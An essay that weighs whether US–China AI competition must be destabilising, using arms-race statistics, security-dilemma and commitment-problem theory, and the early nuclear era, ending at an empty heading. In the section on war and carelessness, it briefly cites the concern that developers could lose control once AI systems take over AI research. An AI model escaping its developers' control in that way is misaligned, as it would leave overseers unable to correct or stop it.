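# Does strategic competition between AI powers have to be destabilising? Lessons from US–Soviet arms control

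## What makes competition between states destabilising?

The United States and China are the two leading AI powers, and they are rivals in much else. At the end of 2026, American companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, offer the most capable models, while the best freely downloadable models are Chinese and some months behind. According to *Closing the Gap Between Threat and Rival*, the 2026 US National Defense Strategy treats China as a challenger whose wealth and military strength are growing, and sets the goal of keeping a "favorable balance of military power". Many people fear that this competition will end in war, or in AI systems that nobody controls. Others think that rivals can compete hard and still be safe, provided they don't pursue certain advantages. They point to the Cold War, in which the United States and the Soviet Union built up nuclear weapons for decades, never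 used them on each other and eventually agreed to limit them.

*Frontier AI* refers to the most capable general AI models at a given time. Developers train and run these models on specialised chips, whose processing power is called *compute*. *Superintelligence* means AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks, including weapons research and AI research. No known system has reached that level. If only one state reached it, that state might gain a *strategic monopoly*, meaning sole possession of a capability that would leave all its rivals at its mercy.

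The idea that rivals should forgo a strategic monopoly and compete elsewhere comes from Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, who wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang of Scale AI. In a podcast interview, Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja's *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (2025), he argued that states would not let one another win a race to superintelligence but could still compete in robotics, AI chips and drones. His precedent was the Cold War. Once both superpowers had the bomb, he said, neither sought a "nuclear monopoly" over the other, and they ended up making agreements. Even if a bid for strategic monopoly is dangerous, competition in chips, robots and drones may still not be safe.

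### Competition, arms races and stability

In *Understanding the Emerging Era of International Competition*, written for the research organisation RAND, Mazarr, Blake and colleagues found no agreed definition of "competition" in world politics. They defined it as an attempt to gain advantage, often over others who seem to pose a threat, by pursuing contested goods such as power, security, wealth, influence or status. Competition in this sense involves some antagonism but stops short of armed conflict. *Strategic competition* is competition of this kind over the long-run power and security of states.

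In *Strategic Rivalries*, Echevarria (2026) reserves the harsher term "strategic rivalry" for contests in which states prioritise weakening one particular opponent's capacity to compete. The difference matters for AI because a state can get ahead in chips either by making better ones or by keeping them from its rival.

An *arms race* is a narrower form of competition in which two or more states build up weapons in response to one another. It may or may not end in war. Nuclear strategists developed the idea of *strategic stability* to judge which contests are dangerous. It combines *crisis stability*, in which rivals have little reason to strike first during a confrontation, with *arms race stability*, in which they have little reason to rush to build more or newer weapons in peacetime.

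Thomas Schelling, an economist, and Morton Halperin, a political scientist, laid the foundations in their 1961 book *Strategy and Arms Control*, although *Negotiating Primacy*, a history of the US–Soviet arms talks of the 1980s, points out that they did not use those exact terms. They argued that the speed of missiles was making it possible to destroy much of an enemy's nuclear force before the enemy could use it. Each side therefore had to be ready to go first or, failing that, to be "a close second", and each side's readiness looked to the other like preparation for an attack. Two governments that both wanted peace could start a war because each believed the other was about to attack.

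Schelling and Halperin wanted rivals to agree on weapons better suited to retaliation than to surprise attack. They also required the balance to be "reasonably secure against shocks, alarms and perturbations".

### Why mutual vulnerability can calm a rivalry

A *second-strike force* consists of nuclear weapons that would survive an enemy's first strike and could be used to retaliate. Submarine-based missiles are the standard example, because an attacker would have to find them before destroying them. When both sides have such a force, neither can disarm the other, so neither gains by striking first. Each side can also wait when a warning is ambiguous, because its weapons would survive an attack. Both populations remain exposed to destruction, which restrains their governments. Wilson (2019), in *Keynes Goes Nuclear*, ranks this among the most important ideas in Cold War nuclear strategy.

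Nobody can defend a country against a large nuclear attack, but the political scientist Robert Jervis observed in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the threat of retaliation works much as a strong defence would. Both sides could have this deterrent at once, and it was cheap. The United States spent less than one per cent of its national product on deterring a direct attack. If a rival spent heavily on a first-strike capability, a state could frustrate it for much smaller sums, so it had no military reason to match every increase in the rival's arsenal.

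By the same logic, even a defensive shield over a country's cities would be destabilising, because its owner could attack without fear of retaliation. A reliable way of finding submarines would have the same effect. Hendrycks applies this reasoning to AI. The Washington Times (2025) quotes him as saying that a superintelligent system might produce a new missile defence or make the oceans transparent, and that such advances would be "very destabilizing".

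Owning nuclear weapons does not automatically create stable deterrence. RAND analyst Albert Wohlstetter rejected the idea of an automatic nuclear balance in an essay that Air & Space Forces Magazine reprinted. He wrote that deterrence in the 1960s would be the product of "sustained intelligent effort and hard choices". Some planners assumed that days of visible troop movements would precede any Soviet attack. In RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter called such assumptions "Western-preferred-Soviet strategies". A force that needs warning to survive cannot be relied on to retaliate after a surprise attack.

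Governments have also used the language of stability to serve their own interests. *Negotiating Primacy* describes how American officials in the 1970s and 1980s condemned heavy Soviet land-based missiles as destabilising while playing down the growing ability of their own weapons to destroy Soviet forces. Soviet negotiators invoked stability to try to limit American missile defences and high-technology weapons. A government that calls a rival's programme destabilising may be describing a real danger, pressing for cuts that would benefit it, or both.

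### The security dilemma

A state can rarely protect itself without alarming others that have no plans to attack it, because the same measures can make them less safe. This is the *security dilemma*. Between the world wars, for example, Britain wanted a navy that could protect its shipping. It had no wish to make Japan insecure, but any navy able to do that job could also raid coasts and cut off trade. The other state then arms in response, and two governments that would both have been content with things as they were end up in a race.

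Jervis showed that the dilemma varies in strength, depending largely on two factors. One is whether attack or defence has the advantage, both in peacetime and in a crisis, which correspond to the two parts of strategic stability. In peacetime, the advantage depends on whether a dollar spent on defence offsets more or less than a dollar spent on attack. If it offsets more, each side can answer a build-up with a smaller one, and the arms race subsides. In a crisis, the advantage depends on whether a state does better by striking or by waiting.

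The other question is whether observers can tell offensive forces from defensive ones. If they can, a state that only wants protection can buy forces that threaten nobody, and a state that starts buying offensive forces gives warning of its intentions. Together, the answers to the two questions give four cases.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive forces look alike** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states must arm and act like aggressors | The dilemma persists, but careful states can all be fairly secure |
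| **Offensive and defensive forces look different** | No dilemma, but aggression can succeed; states get some warning | Doubly stable |

Jervis thought that most of history fell in the top right-hand case. Fortifications usually favoured the defender, but armies that could hold a frontier could generally cross one too. In the nuclear age, he thought the case depended on the type of weapon. Two powers that relied on vulnerable missiles aimed at each other's missiles would be in the doubly dangerous case. If they relied on submarines that nobody could find, and did not take limited nuclear war seriously, they would be in the doubly stable one. If submarine-hunting then became very effective, they would move to the bottom left-hand case, where each side could still show good intentions by leaving the other's submarines alone but would be strongly tempted not to.

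Mistaken beliefs about weapons can make competition destabilising even when the weapons themselves would not. Before 1914, Europe's leaders believed that attack had a great advantage, so they raced to arm and then to mobilise, much as the doubly dangerous case predicts. But trenches and machine guns had given the advantage to defence, and Jervis argued that the powers could have lived in the doubly stable case if they had understood this. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller makes a similar argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks. He argues that even if AI could never make a disarming nuclear strike possible, a government might attack because it feared its rival would soon be able to launch one.

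Jervis's scheme is weakest where it depends on sorting weapons into offensive and defensive kinds. Delegates to the disarmament conferences of the 1930s spent much of their time trying to do this and largely failed. Tanks led the German thrust into France in 1940, yet a well-placed French armoured reserve could have stopped it. Anti-aircraft missiles look purely defensive, but Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them. Jervis conceded most of this but held that some distinctions survive, since a fort, for example, cannot advance into enemy territory. The distinction is less helpful the more mobile and adaptable a technology is, which makes it a poor basis for sorting general-purpose machines into safe and unsafe kinds.

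Competition is also more destabilising when a state stands to lose more by trusting a rival that cheats. A state that a single surprise could destroy can't wait for clear evidence, as a less vulnerable state could, and has to respond to the first ambiguous sign. Jervis thought the best situation was one in which a state would suffer little if its rival cheated on an agreement but a great deal if the agreement collapsed.

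### Why a rival's promises may not reassure

In Jervis's account, states are often unsure what their rivals want. The political scientist James Fearon showed in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that war can happen even without that uncertainty. Two states may understand each other perfectly and both prefer some settlement to fighting, but still fail to reach it because neither can trust the other to keep to the terms later. Fearon called this a *commitment problem*, which arises because no higher authority can enforce agreements between states.

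Competition can be destabilising, first, when there is an advantage to attacking first. Suppose that two states dispute something worth 1 to each of them, that whichever attacks first has a 70 per cent chance of winning it, and that war would cost each side 0.15. Either state can expect 0.55 from attacking (0.7 minus 0.15), so it will keep the peace only if peace gives it at least that much. No division can give both states more than half, so at least one will prefer to attack. If war would instead cost each side 0.25, the minimum falls to 0.45, and a settlement can satisfy both. In Fearon's general result, no peace is self-enforcing once the advantage of attacking first, here 0.7 minus 0.3, exceeds the two sides' combined costs of war.

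Fearon doubted that a first-strike advantage alone starts real wars, since the leaders of 1914 had lived at peace for years with the same weapons. More plausibly, such an advantage narrows the range of settlements that both sides would respect, so an ordinary dispute or misjudgement is more likely to end in war. He also argued that offensive advantages do not always make war more likely. If they only raise the chances of both total victory and total defeat, cautious governments may become less willing to fight.

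Fearon thought another version of the problem was more common. One state is rising, the other expects to be overtaken, and today they could agree on terms that both prefer to war. Once the rising state is stronger, it can demand better terms and its rival will have to give way. It may sincerely promise now to ask for nothing more, but the declining state knows that it will have every reason to use its strength when it has it. If the coming loss of power is large compared with the damage from fighting, the declining state may do better to launch a *preventive attack*, an attack made now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. In Fearon's account, the declining state fears "the peace it will have to accept", and it may attack even if it doesn't expect an invasion.

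German leaders in 1914 feared the growth of Russian military power. A stronger Russia could push harder in the Balkans, and Austrian and German leaders thought this pressure might break up Austria-Hungary. Russia could have lowered the risk of attack by credibly promising restraint, but such a promise was hard to believe because a stronger Russia would have been tempted to press its advantage, whatever it had originally intended. Fearon treated this problem as one cause of the war among several. German leaders also seem to have hoped that Russia would back down, and their fear of decline made them more willing to gamble.

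The problem is especially hard to solve when the disputed thing is itself a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin a few tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, largely because the Finns expected him to use them to press for more, and war followed. Powell (2006) found the same basic mechanism in such disputes, in preventive wars and in pre-emptive attacks. Advanced AI is plausibly such a source of power, since a lead in it could help a state win the next contest.

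A rising state can avoid this problem by giving away or limiting some of its new strength. For this reason, European powers that gained territory sometimes let their neighbours make compensating gains. Hendrycks similarly suggests that states might tolerate a superintelligence project that was multilateral or clearly shared its benefits.

### War and carelessness

Stability in all these theories means the absence of pressure towards war or an arms build-up. People who call AI competition destabilising often also worry that rivals in a hurry will be careless with a dangerous technology. Miles Brundage, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that fierce rivalry leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety and security. He sees this already in the commercial sector and expects the consequences to grow from flawed products to catastrophic failures as the systems become more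 powerful. Hendrycks, in his interview with Frazier, adds that developers could lose control altogether once AI systems take over AI research and rapidly improve it.

These dangers have different causes, so reducing one may not reduce the other. Two states with secure second-strike forces might have no reason to attack each other, yet still race to build AI so fast that one of them loses control of it. A state that developed AI with great care might still frighten its rival into a preventive attack if it succeeded.

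Sarah Kreps, writing in the same collection as Brundage, thinks the greatest danger is a long period when nobody knows how far rivals have got, and she suggests that a faster and more open race could make miscalculation less likely. Brundage considers speed itself a danger. Both could be right, because a faster race might shorten the time in which governments misjudge each other but also leave engineers too little time to find out what their systems will do.

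## How often have arms races led to war?

In the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, disputes between major powers turned into wars more often when both sides had been building up their forces. By most counts, though, the majority of those disputes ended without war, and many wars began without a prior arms race. Political scientists have argued since the late 1970s about how large the difference is and whether the build-ups caused it.

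### Wallace's count and Diehl's recount

Michael Wallace ran the first systematic test in *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979). He took 99 cases from 1816 to 1965 in which two major powers had a serious dispute, meaning that at least one of them threatened force. To decide which cases followed an arms race, he fitted a smooth curve to each power's military spending, worked out how fast spending was growing before the dispute and multiplied the two growth rates. He intended the result to be high only when both powers' spending had grown quickly at the same time.

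Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race by this measure, 23 became wars, compared with only 3 of the other 71. Wallace concluded that arms races were at least an early warning of escalation and might well play a central part in it. James Morrow (1989), in *A Twist of Truth*, called this the "tinderbox hypothesis". On this view, an arms race need not start a dispute, but it makes any dispute more likely to end in war.

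Paul Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation: A Closer Look*, tried to reproduce Wallace's result and could not. One problem was that the index multiplied the two sides' growth rates. It gave the same score when both powers expanded by 10 per cent a year as when one expanded by 25 per cent and the other by 4, so a largely one-sided build-up could count as a race. Another problem was that Wallace split each war into pairs of opponents, so the two world wars supplied most of his 26 cases of escalation. He even counted the Soviet Union and Japan in 1945 as a separate case, although the Second World War had been going on for years.

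Diehl counted whole disputes instead of pairs, and he recorded an arms race only if both sides' average spending growth passed a threshold over a set period before the dispute. His data covered 86 disputes between 1816 and 1970. Of the 12 that followed a mutual build-up, 3 became wars (25 per cent), compared with 10 of the other 74 (14 per cent). With so few cases, chance could easily account for the gap. More than three-quarters of the wars had no mutual build-up before them.

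These small numbers make the results sensitive to definitions. One more war would have raised Diehl's rate from 25 to 33 per cent. Mike Horn, who also avoided splitting disputes into pairs, found in 1984 that war followed at most 9 of 15 six-year arms races and at most 6 of 13 twelve-year ones. Morrow concluded from both recounts that disputes after arms races escalate more often than others, though not as overwhelmingly as Wallace had reported.

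### Sample's larger comparison

In *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997), Susan Sample examined how much of the disagreement came from the choice of measure and cases. She reran the test with Diehl's and Horn's measures on different sets of disputes and found a positive, statistically significant link between arming and war in every combination. Removing the disputed world-war pairs made little difference.

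One of her comparisons applied Diehl's measure to 257 militarised disputes between major states. Of the 53 disputes that followed an arms race, 14 became wars, compared with 17 of the other 204. If arms races had made no difference, about 6 of the 31 wars would have followed one.

| Study | Disputes after an arms race that became wars | Other disputes that became wars |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
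| Diehl | 3 of 12 (25%) | 10 of 74 (14%) |
| Sample, with Diehl's measure | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

Sample's figures are more credible than Wallace's because they hold up under changes in method that his did not. They are also consistent with Diehl's doubts, since nearly three-quarters of the disputes that followed an arms race did not become wars, and more than half of the wars had no arms race before them.

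She also found that the results depend a good deal on how long after a dispute a war can begin and still be counted. Many of the disputes that Wallace and Diehl had both recorded as arms races without war were between countries that fought each other within five years. The same problem affects lists that historians compile by hand. In a 1958 essay, the political scientist Samuel Huntington counted the Anglo-German naval race among those that did not end in war, because he dated its end to 1912, two years before Britain and Germany went to war.

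### Arms races that kept the peace

All of these studies started from disputes, where deterrence had already failed, so they could not test the main argument for arming, which is that it deters threats. If two rivals arm and each then becomes too cautious to threaten the other, there is no dispute and the case never enters the data.

Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, identified arms races without reference to disputes. They studied pairs of strategic rivals between 1816 and 1993, looking for military build-ups in which each side's arming depended on the other's. Rivals that were racing had more disputes and more wars than rivals that were not, and the study found no sign that arms races had helped to deter either.

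This is the strongest evidence against the old maxim that a state that wants peace should prepare for war. But it concerns mutual races, not a state that arms while its rival does not, or one that only maintains an arsenal already large enough to deter an attack.

### Did the arms races cause the wars?

Two states that claim the same province have a reason to arm and to fight, and they might well go to war even if neither built up its arms. In *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, Crescenzi and Diehl (1998) replied to Sample that researchers still had to establish whether the link between arms races and war was direct, indirect or spurious (something else caused both).

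Gibler and his co-authors partly addressed this by comparing rivals with other rivals, rather than with states that barely had dealings with each other. They also used a statistical model that treats getting into a dispute and going to war as separate steps, and the association between arms races and war remained. But hostility between rivals varies over time. If they arm most when they most expect to fight, an arms race will precede war even where it does nothing to cause it.

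The 1930s show how an arms race can contribute to war without being the root cause. According to History News Network's *Do Arms Races Cause Wars?*, Hitler hoped that Britain and France would not rearm while Germany did, so that he could then fight wars of expansion from a position of supremacy. In 1935 and 1936 they began to rearm, hoping to do just enough to deter him and make him negotiate. Their rearmament threatened his lead and pushed him to gamble. His aims would have been dangerous without any race, but the race gave him a reason to act before his advantage shrank, much as Fearon's account of declining states would predict.

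In the political scientist John Vasquez's "steps to war" theory, states usually begin arms races when relations are already bad, but the build-up makes them worse. It deepens mistrust, strengthens hardliners at home, and makes it harder for leaders to take a peaceful way out. If this is right, hostility and arming reinforce each other, and their effects can't be cleanly separated.

Nuclear weapons raise a further doubt about using these figures today. In *The Outcomes of Military Buildups* (2002), Sample extended the comparison to all militarised disputes, including those involving minor states. Mutual build-ups raised the chance of war between two major states and between two minor ones, but not between a major state and a minor one. After the Second World War, they no longer raised the chance of war between major states.

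Nuclear deterrence is an obvious explanation, but its effect can't be isolated in the data, because the post-war decades also brought new alliances, a different distribution of power and fresh memories of a catastrophic war. Major powers have also fought each other so rarely since 1945 that it is hard to tell a lasting change from a few decades of luck. Either way, the figures that make arms races look most dangerous come largely from before any state could destroy another within hours.

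### When arming is the right policy

A government cannot decide whether to arm from an average over two centuries. In *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?* (2004), the political scientist Charles Glaser argued that the decision should depend on the state's situation. If arming is the best available way for the state to protect itself, arming is rational even if war follows. In that case, the danger that led the state to arm is responsible for the war, and the race has no effect of its own. If the state had a better option, its build-up is "suboptimal", leaving the state less safe and making war more likely than it needed to be.

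Glaser named three conditions in which a state that wants only security may do well to race:

- Attack has the advantage over defence, so falling behind even slightly is risky.
- The state is in decline and faces a rising adversary.
- New technology is making obsolete the weapons in which the state held a lead.

Where none of these holds, restraint is usually safer. George Washington University's magazine GW Research (2011) reported Glaser's view that great distances, especially over water, make a state harder to attack. Nuclear weapons do too, and the United States and China have both kinds of protection against each other.

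The adversary's motives matter as well. In *Fear Factor* (2024), Glaser distinguished "greedy" states, which want more than security, from insecure ones. The standard advice is to deter a greedy state by keeping military advantages and showing resolve. The same policy can frighten an insecure state into arming further, which is the security dilemma. On this reasoning, Britain and France were right to rearm against Hitler, even though the arms race they joined ended in war.

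Glaser doubted that governments usually judge their situation well. He examined cases that included Germany's naval build-up from 1898, Japan's build-up between the world wars and the American nuclear build-up in the Cold War, and concluded that nearly all the states had armed against their own interests. He attributed these mistakes to causes inside the state. His conclusions depend on his reading of what each government could have known and done, so they are more open to dispute than a count of wars. But every statistical study above has the weakness of counting necessary and foolish build-ups together, when on his account only the foolish ones make war likelier than it had to be.

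Two of Glaser's conditions are at least somewhat relevant to AI. American officials see China as a rising challenger, and AI might devalue weapons in which the United States now leads. It is much less certain that AI will favour attack over defence, and a government that guessed wrong could build weapons it did not need and alarm its rival.

### Counting models and chips

The measures in these studies would miss most of the present competition in AI. They track military budgets, but private companies develop most frontier AI and pay for most of the chips, largely to sell services to civilians. Both countries could multiply their compute while their defence spending barely changed. Measuring compute instead would overcount, since every commercial data centre would count as an armament. In 1998, Crescenzi and Diehl were already urging researchers to rely less on military spending.

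Intentions are even harder to measure. In a study of Greece and Turkey for the journal *All Azimuth*, Ioannis Nioutsikos argues that motives distinguish an arms race from two simultaneous build-ups, and that research on such pairs has stalled because motives are hard to measure. Chip purchases are harder to interpret than Greek and Turkish weapons purchases. An American company may buy chips to beat another American company, and a Chinese planner may still treat the purchase as a military threat.

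Huntington's essay is a more useful comparison because it separates races in the quantity of weapons from races in their quality. He thought quantitative races were more likely to end in war, and that the risk fell the longer a race of either kind went on. In a qualitative race, a major innovation can make older weapons obsolete and let the side that was behind start again on nearly equal terms. AI rivals are competing in both ways, by accumulating chips and by trying to build better models. So far the qualitative race has gone much as Huntington would have expected, with Chinese developers some months behind the Americans. His reassurance would no longer hold if one side's lead began to widen by itself, for instance because its AI systems had taken over the work of improving AI.

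The historical cases also lack a prize of that size. Mateusz, a researcher writing for Convergence Analysis, points out that nobody expected nuclear or biological weapons to guarantee world domination, as some advocates of racing expect of advanced AI. Past rates of war may understate the risk if leaders come to believe in such a prize. They may overstate it if leaders don't and their second-strike forces remain secure, since most of the wars counted happened before 1945. The counts also leave out accidents, so an AI race in which a developer lost control of its system would be recorded as ending peacefully.

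Sample's 26 per cent applies only to armed rivals already in a militarised dispute, so it is not the chance that the United States and China will fight over AI. Her later work found that disputes over territory were much more likely to escalate than others under almost all circumstances. That makes war between the two countries more likely to start with a confrontation over Taiwan than with a quarrel about AI itself, although an AI race could make both governments readier to fight over Taiwan.

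## Did the United States and the Soviet Union avoid a race for nuclear monopoly?

On the whole, the United States and the Soviet Union did not avoid a race for nuclear monopoly. The United States was the only nuclear power from July 1945, when it tested the first atomic bomb, until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own. During that time, American leaders offered to give up the monopoly only on terms that Moscow was very unlikely to accept, and secretly tried to gain control of the world's high-grade uranium. They did not go to war to stop the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. Hendrycks's claim that neither superpower sought a nuclear monopoly covers only the period after both had the bomb. The claim is closer to the truth for that period, but largely because a monopoly was no longer achievable.

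### What the monopoly was worth

The American arsenal was tiny at first. CNDP India's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, a list of estimates from an Indian disarmament coalition, gives these totals:

| Year | United States | Soviet Union | American weapons per Soviet weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 6 | 0 | – |
| 1946 | 11 | 0 | – |
| 1947 | 32 | 0 | – |
| 1948 | 110 | 0 | – |
| 1949 | 235 | 1 | 235 |
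| 1950 | 369 | 5 | 74 |
| 1953 | 1,436 | 120 | 12 |
| 1956 | 4,618 | 426 | 11 |
| 1960 | 20,434 | 1,605 | 13 |
| 1964 | 31,056 | 5,221 | 6 |

The list's early American figures are probably too high. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) puts the stockpile at 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948. The list's figure for 1962, 27,387 weapons, is also about 7 per cent higher than the official total in the Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024).

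Even these few bombs would have been hard to use. The armed forces had trouble assembling and delivering them, and planners knew too little about Soviet territory to choose targets well. According to the historian David Holloway, a committee of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the American armed services) concluded in May 1949 that dropping atomic bombs on seventy cities would not be enough to bring about a Soviet defeat. The Chiefs wrote that assumption into their emergency war plan.

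The Soviet army could also have retaliated against America's allies. After demobilisation it still had 175 divisions, while the Western powers had fewer than 800,000 soldiers on the European mainland. Zaidi and Dafoe think an American attack would probably have led to a general war in which Soviet forces occupied Europe and parts of Asia for at least a year.

The bomb also gave American diplomats little leverage. James Byrnes, Truman's Secretary of State, first took a hard line with the Soviets, but he turned towards cooperation in late 1945 after finding that the bomb was not helping him in negotiations. The United States had a nuclear monopoly but not a strategic monopoly, because although it could have killed enormous numbers of Soviet civilians, it couldn't make the Soviet government do as it wished.

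### The failure of international control

American officials seriously discussed giving up the bomb. In January 1946 the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission to study the question. Secretary of State James Byrnes asked a committee under his deputy Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power agency, to work out an American position. Their expert advisers, who included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, wrote most of the resulting report.

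The Acheson–Lilienthal report of March 1946 assumed that inspections alone could not keep nuclear energy peaceful. It proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and carry out every activity with a military use. States could run civilian power plants under licence, using "denatured" fuel supplied by the authority, which the experts wrongly believed nobody could turn into a bomb. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that no state would gain a decisive advantage if the system collapsed.

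The United States would hand over its bombs in the last stage, and the report set no date for it to stop making them. Bernard Baruch, the financier whom Truman chose to present the plan, made it even less attractive to the Soviet Union. On 14 June 1946 he introduced his version as a choice "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams, 2005). His version promised swift punishment for violators, possibly including atomic attack, and removed the Security Council veto on atomic matters. The Soviet Union relied on that veto because America's allies dominated the United Nations. The first step would be a survey of Soviet resources.

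Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would agree never to make or use atomic weapons and, within three months of the treaty taking effect, would destroy any they had. An international committee would monitor compliance, but each state would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would remain.

Under the sequence Baruch proposed, the Soviet Union would have revealed its uranium reserves and the state of its research while the United States went on making bombs. Henry Wallace, the American Secretary of Commerce, pointed out that these two secrets were the Soviets' only bargaining chips, and that Washington was asking for both before deciding whether to go ahead. The Americans could then have walked away with the information, having given up little. Under Gromyko's sequence, the United States would have given up its main counterweight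 to the Soviet army before it could know whether the Soviets had a secret bomb programme. This was a very clear case of Fearon's commitment problem, because whichever side moved first would have been weaker when the time came for the other to keep its promise.

Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that a better sequence of steps would have helped, because the problem was inspection itself. Inspectors with enough access to rule out a secret programme would also have found the sites that American bombers would need to hit. The Soviets had reason to fear such an attack, since prominent Americans were calling for one.

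Much of the argument in 1946 was instead about the veto, which hardly mattered. If a great power had broken the treaty, the others could have threatened war with or without a vote in the Security Council. But Baruch had told the American public that the veto was essential, which made it hard for him to compromise. In December the commission approved his plan by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not go ahead without Soviet consent.

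Neither government had much faith in its own offer by then. Washington had given up hope of agreement by the middle of 1946 and was negotiating mainly so that Moscow would be blamed for the failure. Historians think the Soviet Union proposed Gromyko's plan largely for propaganda, and perhaps to learn more about the American programme. Stalin had been fully committed to building a bomb since August 1945. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would never have given up the bomb.

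American confidence made a bargain even less likely. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the wartime bomb project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile, and one war plan assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956. Officials who expected such a long lead had little reason to trade it away. In September 1944 two government science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned that other countries could catch up within four years, and the Soviet Union did so in just under five.

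### The argument for attacking first

A preventive attack might have stopped a Soviet bomb even if agreement could not. Several senior generals, including Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay, favoured using force while the American monopoly lasted. The military analyst George Eliot wanted to give Moscow an ultimatum to accept the Baruch Plan or face atomic attacks on its nuclear sites. Bertrand Russell, the philosopher and pacifist, called for the United States to threaten war. One audience member recalled him arguing that war between the two powers was inevitable and would be far worse once both had the bomb.

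Gentile writes that leaders were often cryptic when they recommended preventive war, because it offended a strong American belief in never striking first, but that the idea still influenced post-war planning.

Truman had several reasons not to attack the Soviet Union before 1949. The public was tired of war and wanted soldiers brought home. American forces were too weak to defeat it, and planners didn't know where all the Soviet nuclear sites were. Many officials thought that alliances and economic aid to Europe could contain Soviet expansion without a war.

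American ignorance of the Soviet programme also helped to keep the peace. Officials in Washington knew so little about it, and were so sure of their own lead, that many opposed even setting up a system to detect Soviet tests. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that good intelligence on Soviet progress could have brought the demand for war to a head. Transparency between rivals can therefore be destabilising, because a government that knows its rival is a year from a decisive weapon, and where the work is going on, has both a reason to attack and a list of targets.

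Support for preventive war grew after the Soviet test had already ended the monopoly it was meant to protect. In February 1950 *Newsweek* reported that some members of Congress were discussing the subject for the first time. The historian Marc Trachtenberg, in *A "Wasting Asset"*, found such thinking surprisingly common among officials in the early 1950s. The United States still had a large lead, but each new Soviet bomb reduced its value.

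Between February and April 1950, a State Department team under Paul Nitze wrote NSC-68, a secret review of American strategy. According to *America's Cold Warrior*, Nitze thought the prospect of war "considerably greater" than it had been the previous autumn. Yet NSC-68 rejected preventive war. It held that most Americans would find an unprovoked attack repugnant, and that atomic bombing alone would neither make the Soviet leaders surrender nor stop their armies from overrunning most of Eurasia. That September, after the Secretary of the Navy had publicly proposed starting a war to secure peace, Truman told the country that preventive war was a weapon of dictators.

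In private, Eisenhower came closer to the idea of preventive war. In September 1953, a month after the Soviet Union tested its first thermonuclear device, he wrote to his Secretary of State that the United States might one day have to consider whether its duty to future generations required it to start a war at the best moment. By the summer of 1954 he firmly opposed the idea. He told reporters that he would not seriously listen to anyone who proposed preventive war, and he asked a group of officers what they would do with a victory that left everything from the Elbe to Vladivostok in ruins and without a government. Around the end of that year, his administration ruled out preventive war in its formal statement of security policy.

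In Fearon's terms, the United States was a declining power with good reason to fear its rival growing stronger, yet it chose not to attack. Moral objections were part of the reason, but the harm it expected from a war was at least as important. The Soviet Union could have retaliated against Western Europe from the beginning, and by the mid-1950s it was becoming able to strike American cities too.

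### The hydrogen bomb

The best opportunity for restraint came in the autumn of 1949. Some American physicists, most prominently Edward Teller, wanted to answer the Soviet test with a hydrogen bomb, which gets much of its energy from fusing light atoms and can be hundreds of times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. Neither side had one, and nobody yet knew whether it would work.

The US Atomic Energy Commission put the question to its scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer. In October all eight who attended advised against a crash programme. Six wanted the United States to set an example by renouncing the weapon unconditionally. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called it an evil thing "considered in any light" but made American restraint conditional on that of other countries. They suggested inviting all nations to join the United States in a pledge not to develop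 such weapons.

The Fermi–Rabi proposal avoided the problems that had defeated the Baruch Plan. No country had a hydrogen bomb, so none had to disarm first. The pledge also did not need inspectors on Soviet soil. A hydrogen bomb was a new design that would need testing, and other countries could probably detect a test from a distance, as American aircraft had just done by collecting radioactive dust from the Soviet atomic explosion. If the Soviet Union cheated, the United States could still retaliate with its atomic bombs. The proposal therefore met much of Jervis's standard for a good agreement, in which a state suffers little if its rival cheats.

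The pledge also had weaknesses. Scientists on either side could have continued theoretical work in secret, so a government that broke the pledge might have started years ahead. Americans would also have had to trust Stalin weeks after he had ended their nuclear monopoly, much sooner than most of them expected.

Truman never made the offer. On 31 January 1950, after his advisers confirmed in a short meeting that the Soviet Union could build a hydrogen bomb, he announced that American work on the weapon would continue. He did not want the Soviet Union to have it first. The United States exploded its first full-scale hydrogen device in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a smaller, less advanced thermonuclear design in August 1953 and a full two-stage hydrogen bomb in November 1955.

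Soviet physicists had been working on thermonuclear designs since before Truman's announcement, so the Soviet programme was not simply a reply to the American one. Andrei Sakharov, a leading designer in the Soviet programme, later wrote that Stalin would have seen American restraint as either a trick or a sign of weakness, and would have continued the work either way. His testimony is strong evidence of how Stalin would have reacted if the Americans had stopped on their own, but not of how he would have reacted to a mutual ban that either side could monitor from outside. Nobody proposed such a ban to Moscow, so we don't know whether Stalin would have accepted it.

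### Plans to stop China's bomb

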